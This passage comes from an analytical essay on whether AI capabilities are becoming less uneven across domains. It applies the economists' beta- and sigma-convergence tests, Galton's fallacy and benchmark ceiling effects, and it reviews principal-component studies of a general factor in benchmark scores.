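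The efficiency factor in the formula for effective compute therefore differs between domains. A new training method might multiply effective compute by 100 in competition mathematics and barely change it in reading clocks. The lag between the two domains, measured in compute, would then mostly reflect which tasks a company had chosen to train on. Davidson acknowledges that his framework models software and compute as inputs but not data or training environments. Training compute can also differ enormously between domains for reasons unrelated to model size. AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned to play StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train.

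Training compute does not include the compute a model uses at run time. A reasoning model can work on a problem for seconds or hours, and its score depends on how long the tester allows. Domains where extra thinking helps will look closer to the frontier when the tester allows more time. A lag measured in training compute should therefore be reported with the run-time limit, just as AISI states a token cap for its cyber horizons.

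The frontier also mixes models, because it takes the best one in each domain. Claude models have an edge in coding, for example, while Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If one company holds the coding record and another the geography record, the compute distance between the two domains is measured between models trained in different ways.

Companies rarely publish how they divide training compute among domains, so outsiders can't correct for any of this. The practical risk is greatest for domains that lag because nobody has built good practice tasks for them. In the table, computer use is 2.6 to 5.7 orders of magnitude of compute behind software, a gap that would take two to four years to close at those growth rates. If computer use lags because it lacks realistic tasks with automatic scoring, a company that builds them could close much of the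 gap with a small fraction of that compute.

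## Sigma-convergence and beta-convergence

The lag compares one domain with another. For a whole capability profile, we can ask whether the weak domains improve faster than the strong ones and whether the profile becomes more even. Economists asked the same two questions when they studied whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones, and they found that the answers can differ. They call it *beta-convergence* when poorer economies grow faster than richer ones, and *sigma-convergence* when the spread of incomes falls.

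### The definitions

Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1991), in *Convergence across States and Regions*, used both concepts to study incomes in the United States and Western Europe. For AI, let $x_{i,t}$ be the frontier's standing in domain $i$ at date $t$, on a scale that all the domains share. The growth equation is

$$x_{i,t+1} - x_{i,t} = a - \beta x_{i,t} + u_{i,t+1}$$

The constant $a$ is the same for every domain, and the shock $u$ covers anything else that affects one domain in one period, such as a new training method that suits it. Beta-convergence means that $\beta$ is above zero. If $\beta = 0.2$, a domain that starts one unit below another gains 0.2 units more per period on average. Economists usually apply the equation to the logarithm of income. For AI, the logarithm of the time horizon or the log-odds of a score could replace it.

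Sigma-convergence means that the standard deviation across the $n$ domains falls from one date to the next:

$$\sigma_{t+1} < \sigma_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_t)^2$$

According to Barro and Sala-i-Martin, beta-convergence is the relevant concept for asking how fast a particular economy will approach the average, and sigma-convergence for studying the whole distribution. Forecasting when computer use will reach the level of other domains therefore requires $\beta$, while a claim that AI is becoming less jagged is about $\sigma$.

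Economists have found strong evidence of beta-convergence among US states. Across 47 states and territories, the correlation between income in 1880 and growth over the next 108 years was −0.93. The income gap between a typical poor state and a typical rich one closed by roughly 2% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 35 years.

Growth theory attributes this to diminishing returns to capital. An extra machine adds more output where machines are scarce, so a poor economy grows faster at the same rate of saving. AI has no accepted equivalent. Neglected domains may offer easy gains, and methods developed for mathematics may transfer to weaker domains, but companies may also keep investing where they already do well. The sign of $\beta$ for AI is therefore an open empirical question.

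### Why the spread can grow while laggards catch up

The growth equation can be rewritten as $x_{i,t+1} = a + (1-\beta)x_{i,t} + u_{i,t+1}$. Subtracting the mean across domains leaves each domain's distance from the average, $d_{i,t}$. The constant drops out, and if the shocks average zero,

$$d_{i,t+1} = (1-\beta)\,d_{i,t} + u_{i,t+1}$$

Squaring both sides gives three terms: $(1-\beta)^2 d_{i,t}^2$, the squared shock, and a product of the shock and the old distance. If the shocks are unrelated to how far ahead or behind a domain already was, that product averages to about zero over many domains. What remains is

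$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = (1-\beta)^2\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_u^2$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the shocks. Catch-up shrinks the old spread, and new shocks add to it. The two effects balance at the long-run variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{1-(1-\beta)^2}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and the shocks have variance 0.5. If the variance across domains is 1 today, it will be $0.64 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1.14$ next period and will approach $0.5/0.36 = 1.39$ in the long run. The table also shows what happens with the same $\beta$ and shocks if the variance starts at 2.

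| Period | Variance, starting at 1 | Variance, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| After 1 period | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| After 2 periods | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| After 3 periods | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Long run | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In both columns, two domains that start 2 units apart will be 1.6 units apart after one period, on average. When the variance starts at 1, it still grows, because shocks spread the domains apart faster than catch-up brings them together. With shocks this large, the variance would fall from 1 only if $\beta$ exceeded 0.29.

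So beta-convergence is not sufficient for sigma-convergence. It is necessary, and the proof needs no assumption about shocks. If $g_i$ is domain $i$'s measured gain, then for any set of numbers

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, g) + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

The variance of the gains cannot be negative, so the spread can fall only if the covariance between starting level and gain is negative. This means that domains that started lower must have tended to gain more.

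Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, found beta-convergence without sigma-convergence across 3,058 US counties from 1970 to 1998. Poorer counties grew faster, with an estimated $\beta$ of 2.4% or 6.6% a year depending on the method, but the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.273 to 0.289. Within states, the spread between counties rose significantly in 24 and fell significantly in only two. The Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality, fell slightly for the country as a whole. Young and colleagues suggest that most counties may have been converging while a minority moved into a long tail of high incomes. Similarly, a few AI domains that pull far ahead could widen the overall spread even if most domains are converging.

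*The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis* (Sala-i-Martin, 1996) found both sigma-convergence and beta-convergence among US states, Japanese prefectures and the regions of several European countries, but a growing spread among 110 countries.

The countries in that sample show only *conditional* beta-convergence, meaning each approaches its own long-run path. Young and colleagues point out that this can itself create a spread. Suppose two AI domains both stand at 2, but one is already on its long-run path while the other is heading for a path 4 units higher. If the second domain covers half the remaining distance each period, the gap between them grows from 0 to 2, 3 and then 3.5. The gap grows because both domains follow the catch-up equation throughout. Domains whose answers a program can check may well have a higher long-run path than domains that need a person to check them.

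Shocks that hit several domains at once also distort the estimate of $\beta$. *Convergence* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1992) estimated a $\beta$ of −1.2% a year for US states in the 1920s, which suggests divergence. After controlling for the states' mix of industries, the estimate became +2.2%. Reinforcement learning since late 2024 may have been a similar shock for AI, because it favoured mathematics and coding. If those domains were already ahead, a regression covering the period would understate any underlying tendency for weaker domains to catch up.

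### Catch-up that is only noise

Even when the estimate of $\beta$ is clearly positive, the convergence may be an illusion. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) traces the problem to a 1930s book in which Horace Secrist claimed that businesses were converging. Secrist grouped firms by their results in the first year and found that the groups drew together. The statistician Harold Hotelling replied that grouping the same firms by their results in the last year would make the groups move apart.

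The illusion arises because a high first measurement is often partly luck, which usually doesn't repeat. In this invented example, four domains all truly improve from 50 to 70, but each measurement is 10 points too high or too low.

| Domain | Measured at first date | Measured at second date | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| R | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| S | 40 | 60 | 20 |

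The domains that started at 40 gained 30 points on average, and those that started at 60 gained 10, which looks like rapid catch-up. Grouping the same domains by final score instead suggests divergence, because those that finished at 80 gained 30 points on average and those that finished at 60 gained 10. The standard deviation of the scores is 10 at both dates.

In general, if all domains truly improve by the same amount, noise alone produces

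$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the measurement errors at the first date and $\sigma_\theta^2$ that of the domains' true standings. If a fifth of the variance in starting scores is noise, the regression will show a $\beta$ of 0.2 with no catch-up at all.

Economists also call this *Galton's fallacy*, after Francis Galton's finding that the sons of tall fathers tend to be shorter than their fathers, although the population does not become more uniform in height. Danny Quah proved in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993) that a regression of growth on starting level can give a coefficient of either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same. Barro and Sala-i-Martin accept this but still consider $\beta$ worth studying. In a sports league, for example, the spread of the rankings can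 never change, but one can still ask how quickly the bottom teams recover.

Friedman took his example from a respected book on productivity, which plotted the growth of 16 industrialised countries from 1950 to 1979 against their starting levels and showed the expected downward slope. When he plotted growth against final levels instead, he found essentially no relation among the countries other than Japan and the United States. He still thought the book's thesis was right, because the coefficient of variation across the countries had fallen. Hotelling had called for this test, "a consistent diminution of variance", in 1933.

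Studies now commonly check for $\sigma$-convergence as well as $\beta$-convergence. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026), a study of districts in western India, found a convergence rate of about 5% a year. Because regression to the mean could also produce such a rate, the study treats the result as incomplete without a fall in dispersion.

The variance test also assumes that measurement errors are equally large at both dates, a weakness Friedman credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with pointing out. If the true variance stays at 1 while the variance of the errors falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the measured variance falls from 1.3 to 1.1. Friedman thought better data might explain much of the apparent convergence between 1860 and 1940. For AI, replacing small benchmarks with larger ones could likewise reduce the measured variance without any true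 convergence.

### The ceiling on percentage scores

Benchmark scores, unlike incomes, have an upper limit. A domain at 95% can gain at most 5 points, so on a percentage scale the strongest domains must grow slowly however much the underlying ability improves. In the table, three invented domains each improve by one unit of log-odds.

| | Start | End | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
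| Domain 1 | 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 |
| Domain 2 | 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 1 |
| Domain 3 | 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 1 |

Measured in points, $\beta$ is 0.44 and the standard deviation drops from 18.7 to 10.6, so the domains pass both tests for convergence. In log-odds, $\beta$ is zero and the spread does not change. The percentage scale also compresses differences near the bottom. A domain that starts at 5% and gains one unit of log-odds rises only 7.5 points, to 12.5%, so a set of very hard benchmarks can show divergence in points simply because of the scale.

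The ceiling affects real data. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, average accuracy generally rises from one evaluation period to the next, and the later models come close to saturating the easier benchmarks. Point gains on those benchmarks would be a poor measure of progress in the domain.

Log-odds remove this trap but make Friedman's worse near the ceiling. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 50% score is 5 points, or 0.20 in log-odds. For a score of 95%, it is only 2.2 points but 0.46 in log-odds, and for 99% it is about 1 in log-odds. A system whose true score is 95% but that happens to get 98 questions right starts almost a full unit too high. Its next measured gain will probably be too small, which will look like catch-up by the weaker domains in the regression. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 3% of a benchmark's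 questions, a perfect system scores about 97%, and measured progress stops at 3.5 in log-odds.

One remedy for saturation is to leave out scores above, say, 90%, but that excludes the leading domains, and the test is meant to compare their progress with that of the lagging domains. A better remedy is to switch the leading domain to a harder benchmark before the current one saturates, which requires a way to link the two benchmarks' scales.

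### Both tests on AI domains

Both tests come from economics, and nobody appears to have published either one for AI domains. Most of the available measures are unsuitable because they don't put the domains on a shared scale. For example, the four domain abilities in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* all rise with release date, but each has its own zero and unit. Shifting one domain's scale could change which domain started lower, and with it the sign of $\beta$.

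Time horizons share a unit across domains, so the tests are at least possible. A rough calculation based on Thomas Kwa's preliminary 2025 comparison of domains assumes horizons of 100 minutes in mathematics, software and self-driving, and 1 minute in computer use. It also assumes that the horizon grew 50-fold in one year in mathematics, grew sixfold in three years in self-driving, and doubled every 4 months in software. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, so the calculation provisionally gives computer use the same growth rate as software.

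| Domain | Horizon a year earlier | Horizon in 2025 | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 minutes | 100 minutes | 5.6 |
| Software | 12.5 minutes | 100 minutes | 3.0 |
| Self-driving | 55 minutes | 100 minutes | 0.9 |
| Computer use | 7.5 seconds | 1 minute | 3.0 |

Regressing the doublings gained on the logarithm of the starting horizon gives a $\beta$ of 0.25 a year. The standard deviation falls from 3.3 doublings to 2.9. On these figures, the domains are converging by both tests.

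The result is very fragile. The 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ runs from −1.1 to 1.6, which includes everything from rapid divergence to laggards overtaking leaders within a year. Without self-driving, $\beta$ is −0.05 and the spread widens from 2.7 to 3.1 doublings. The result depends just as much on the assumed growth of computer use. The next table shows the results if the computer-use horizon doubled every 2.5 or 17 months instead of every 4.

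| Doubling time for computer use | $\beta$ | Standard deviation a year earlier | Standard deviation in 2025 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 0.34 | 4.0 | 2.9 | narrower |
| 4 months | 0.25 | 3.3 | 2.9 | narrower |
| 17 months | 0.15 | 2.5 | 2.9 | wider |

In the last row, domains with lower horizons still grow faster on average, yet the spread widens, as it did among the American counties. Mathematics catches up with software and driving, which makes $\beta$ positive, while computer use falls further behind.

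The choice of domains also favours convergence here. Three of the four ended at about the same level, so whichever of them started lowest must have grown fastest. Researchers will find beta-convergence for this reason whenever they pick domains because AI now does well in all of them. A fair test would choose the domains at the earlier date and follow every one, including those where progress stalled.

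Using all nine of METR's domains would be better than using four, but nine is still a small sample. With nine points, a negative correlation between starting horizon and growth must be stronger than about −0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. In a standard variance-ratio test, which treats the two dates as separate samples, the standard deviation would have to change by a factor of about 2.1 to be significant. Young and colleagues could detect a change of 5.8% with the same kind of test because they had more than 3,000 counties.

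The variance formula is also less reliable in small samples, because it relies on the product of shocks and old distances averaging out. In the worked example, the variance should rise from 1 to 1.14. With only nine domains and normally distributed shocks, it would fall by chance more than 40% of the time. Measurements at more than two dates would help, unless the dates are so close together that the same models hold the records.

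Splitting the domains into smaller ones would give more data points, but it can also change whether the data show convergence. In the Indian study, the larger divisions converged while incomes within several lagging districts diverged. In the district of Akola, the coefficient of variation across subdistricts rose from 0.118 to 0.376. Similarly, coding could catch up with mathematics on average while the gap between fixing small bugs and maintaining a large system grows.

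## The strength of a general factor

Convergence tests need a scale that all the domains share, and few such scales exist, but correlations can be computed without one. Doubling every score on a coding benchmark, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change its correlation with a mathematics benchmark, and a rank correlation stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Several groups have therefore asked whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. They usually find a strong *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that explains most of the variation in models' scores.

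A strong general factor is compatible with jaggedness, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how far apart one model's own abilities lie. The ADeLe Team, however, calls it inconsistent to accept both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their profiles are jagged.

### From a table of scores to three statistics

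The most common method is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst standardizes each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum, under the same constraint, that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, up to $K$ components for $K$ benchmarks.

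The variances of these components are the *eigenvalues* of the table of correlations, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_K$. They add up to $K$, because each standardized column contributes a variance of 1. Three statistics measure how dominant the first component is:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{K}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

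Here $\rho_1$ is the share of variance that the first component explains, and $\delta$ is its size relative to the second. The effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is 1 when one component explains all the variance and $K$ when all the components are equally large.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first eigenvalue is $1 + (K-1)r$ and each of the others is $1 - r$. With three benchmarks, this gives:

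| Correlation of each pair | Eigenvalues | Share of the first component | Ratio of the first two | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 3 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 87% | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 100% | unlimited | 1 |

When the correlations differ between pairs, the first component's share is at least $(1 + (K-1)\bar{r})/K$, where $\bar{r}$ is their average. This lower bound lets readers compare studies that report only an average correlation.

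Many studies use *factor analysis* instead of PCA. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, PCA treats all the variation in scores as shared, while factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term to cover, for instance, quirks in its question wording. Factor analysis therefore usually gives a lower share of variance explained. If four benchmarks all correlate at 0.73, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance and a single common factor explains 73%.

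Analysts often use *parallel analysis* to decide how many components are real. They shuffle each column many times, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

### A perfect factor with a growing gap

Suppose a model's mathematics score equals its underlying ability and its coding score equals half that ability, on a scale both domains share.

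| Underlying ability | Mathematics | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the domains is exactly 1, the first component explains all the variance, and the effective number of dimensions is 1. Yet the gap between the domains doubles whenever the ability doubles. All three statistics would be the same if coding were a hundredth of the ability instead of half, because standardizing divides each column by its own spread and leaves two identical columns. Correlation therefore doesn't measure differences in level between domains.

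The general factor can also be weak when the frontier is even. Suppose four models score 40% and 40%, 40% and 60%, 60% and 40%, and 60% and 60% in the two domains. The correlation is zero, and the first component explains 50% of the variance, the minimum with two benchmarks. The frontier score is 60% in both domains.

Real scores behave in the same way. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on twelve tests. Winogrande, a test of ambiguous sentences, correlated at 0.91 with a set of questions on law, ethics and philosophy, although the average scores were 74% and 51%. Two sets of elementary mathematics questions had nearly equal averages, 33% and 31%, but they correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the study. (Both sets are short, and noise lowers correlations.)

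A strong general factor does not mean that domains improve at the same speed. In the data behind *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gap between them therefore changed by about 25 points a year, even though the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks that included both.

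### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were early to apply factor analysis to language models. They found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large evaluation suite, and interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) and negatively with language-modelling scores (−0.50), so these two factors could move in opposite directions.

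These three shares understate the general factor's strength because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which redistributes variance among them to make them easier to interpret. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so an unrotated first component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. The factor model also fitted poorly, which they attributed to the small sample.

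Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on Hugging Face, a public repository. They expected four broad abilities borrowed from theories of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people, and the tests correlated at 0.73 on average.

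Part of this difference comes from the tests. Human tests are short because people tire, while half of the tests in this study had 300 questions or more. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human range of 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac also concede that their tests were more alike than a full human battery, which may have inflated the factor's strength.

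Two newer analyses use more recent benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI gives every benchmark a positive weight but explains only about half the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, factor-analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

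The second component in Epoch's data is borderline significant. It has positive weights on computer use and other multi-step tasks, such as OSWorld, and negative weights on questions about videos and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. An Epoch researcher first interpreted it as strength in agentic tasks and weakness in vision and mathematics, and a colleague then recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

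In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. (One passage of the analysis reverses these last two figures, but its summary and argument fit the order given here.) If mathematics benchmarks predict success in coding nearly as well as other coding benchmarks do, categories explain little of how models rank.

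A typical correlation of 0.73 would normally imply a first component that explains roughly 75% of the variance, but Epoch's PCA found about half. The two analyses used different samples and methods. For the correlations, Epoch kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark. For the PCA, it kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, converted the scores to log-odds, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. Epoch's data can therefore show a moderate or a strong general factor, depending on which models and benchmarks are included.

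### Release dates, model size and the choice of tests

The models' release dates strongly affect the correlations. GPT-2 is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so a sample that contains both will show high correlations however the abilities are related. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for benchmarks to rank models differently.

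The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a common ability and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 1. If the common ability has variance $V$ across models, two benchmarks correlate at

$$r = \frac{V}{V+1}$$

If the sample covers a long period, the common ability might have a standard deviation of 3, so $V$ is 9 and the correlation is 0.90. If it covers a shorter period and the standard deviation is only 1.7, $V$ is about 3 and the correlation is 0.75, even though the models in both samples are equally specialised.

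Model size has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. Removing the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%. Correcting for size and date makes sense when looking for a single ability behind the scores, but not when predicting whether larger models next year will be better at everything.

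The strength of a general factor also depends on the scale of the scores. In Kearns's factor analysis of raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Converting the scores to a log-odds scale was enough to remove that dominance, with the three largest factors then accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns had expected to remove it by modelling size explicitly, but adding model size after the conversion hardly changed these figures.

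Saturated benchmarks lower the correlations between benchmarks. Once the leading models all score between 93% and 95% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly due to chance or faulty questions, which don't carry over to other tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimates that frontier scores level off at about 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond.

The strength of the factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In Krakauer's data the first component explains 93% of the variance on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), 90% when he adds GPQA Diamond, and about 62% when he also adds MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. HumanEval, a coding test, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro. Part of the drop comes from the smaller set of models, since only nine had scores on all six tests, compared with 22 on the first four.

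The ADeLe Team makes the more basic objection that factor analysis detects only abilities on which models differ. If every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the variation and no factor appears for it. If all current models were to read about 10% of clocks correctly, for example, clock reading would be the weakest point in every capability profile, but factor analysis would not detect it. The team attributes the conflicting results (three factors, one, or two) to the changing population of models and to narrow sets of tests. Epoch's PCA, for instance, relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

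This is a strong reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities. Factors found in people are much more stable than those found in AI systems, because human populations change slowly and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests.

### Did the factor rise and fall?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is the main attempt to track the general factor over time. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and divided those years into four periods by the dominant development method. For each period, he ran a PCA on the four benchmarks with the best coverage. He concludes that the general factor peaked while all companies were building ever larger models with the same method, and weakened as they specialised.

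| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

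The correction is needed because the published values can't all be right. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 4. In the earliest period the first eigenvalue is 79% of 4, or 3.16, and adding the second, 1.24, gives 4.40. The likely cause is the paper's formula, which divides by the number of models $n$ in the standard deviation used to standardize scores, but by $n-1$ when computing correlations. That inflates every eigenvalue by $n/(n-1)$, or 1.5 for three models. Dividing 1.24 by 1.5 gives 0.83, and 3.16 and 0.83 add up to 4 apart from rounding.

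The paper's figures support this correction. Its appendix lists second eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the corrected values. The reported first eigenvalue for the latest period is 1.8 times the second, which fits a second eigenvalue of 1.41 but not 1.88. After the correction, the second eigenvalue for the earliest period falls below the Kaiser criterion's threshold of 1, so the apparent second factor disappears. The second eigenvalue for the latest period is still above 1.

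But three or four models are too few to estimate a factor. Once the averages are subtracted, three models can differ along only two directions, so the first component must explain at least half the variance. If the scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated random numbers from a bell curve, it would explain about 72% on average with three models and a little over 60% with four. The observed 79% and 64% are close to these chance averages, so neither the rise from the earliest period nor the fall in the latest is evidence about AI.

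The remaining drop, from 92% to 80%, is between the two middle periods, which have eight and seven models. In both periods the first eigenvalue is far above what shuffled data give ($p$ below 0.001), so there was a general factor each time. The drop itself is much less certain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks across eight models has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 across seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging over the six pairs of benchmarks narrows these intervals only somewhat, because all the pairs come from the same few models.

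Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the drop, since the models in each period came out within a few months of each other. He also finds that on five benchmarks the later period's share, 77%, equals the share for all the models once he removes the time trend. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. The earlier period also includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway from there to the strongest. In the simple model above, reducing the standard deviation of common ability from 3 to 1.7 lowers the first component's share on four benchmarks from 92% to 81%, even though specialisation doesn't change. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which left less room for the best models to differ.

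When Krakauer adds models one at a time and recomputes the factor on the four benchmarks, its share of the variance never falls below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. A test for a break in this series gives $p = 0.004$, but he warns that successive values share all but one of their models, which violates the test's assumptions. He also reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. Those values can't describe the full set of 19 models, because a first component with 90% of the variance limits the effective number of dimensions to about 1.23.

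His permutation tests support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. In all seven analyses with enough data, parallel analysis retains only the first component. The latest period has too few models for the test, so he calls the second factor there a "descriptive observation". He treats the results as provisional until more benchmark data exist.

The paper also claims that specialisation shows up once the general factor is taken out. After Krakauer subtracts the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off, in which getting better at one kind of task costs something at another. But subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average standardized score.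 What is left for each model adds up to about zero, and if the benchmarks have equal leftover variance, their average correlation must be

$$\bar{r}_{\text{left}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five benchmarks that is −0.25, so the reported −0.24 would appear even if no model had sacrificed performance in one domain to improve in another.

In the leftover correlations, MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). When Krakauer removes only the time trend, the same pairs correlate at 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Some models of a given date seem to lean towards hard reasoning and others towards routine calculation and short programs, but the difference is small next to the general factor.

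### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would each produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a company can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want models that can do many things, so companies fund progress in all the abilities at once.

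The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text, and so overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the deep world, each domain's response to the common ability determines the gaps between domains, as in the example where coding rises half as fast as mathematics. A company could not close that gap by working on coding. In the contingent world, the gap depends on where companies spend their money, so it could close quickly or stay open indefinitely. Domains need not converge in either world. Scores rise together in both, so we cannot use the strength of the factor to tell which world we are in.

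Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks companies' spending on practice environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though companies might spend this money even if training on one task helped a great deal with others.

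Epoch thinks a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on, then see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models have trained on, and the choice of benchmark would be biased because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models three adapted psychological tests. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. But the image version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across the six models with scores on both.

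With so few models, these figures are rough. A correlation of 0.09 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the low correlation suggests that the single factor in the 156-model analysis partly reflects standard benchmarks being mostly text. Absolute scores differed as well as rankings. On a hard search puzzle that required keeping track of which boxes had already been opened, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

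## How measurement noise inflates the spread

Noise pulls the correlations between benchmarks towards zero, but it makes the spread between domains look larger. A system that is equally good at everything still looks jagged because it gets a different score in each domain. Each benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and the system may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

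### True spread plus noise

Suppose the measured score in domain $i$ is the system's true standing plus an error:

$$x_i = \theta_i + e_i$$

The true standing $\theta_i$ is the score the system would average on an endless supply of similar questions. The error averages zero over repeated tests, and its typical size is the *standard error* $s_i$. A domain's distance from the mean score is then its true distance plus the distance of its error from the mean error. Squaring that sum gives the squared true distance, the squared error distance and a product of the two, which averages zero. If the errors in different domains are also unrelated to each other, the expected variance across $n$ domains is

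$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = S_\theta^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

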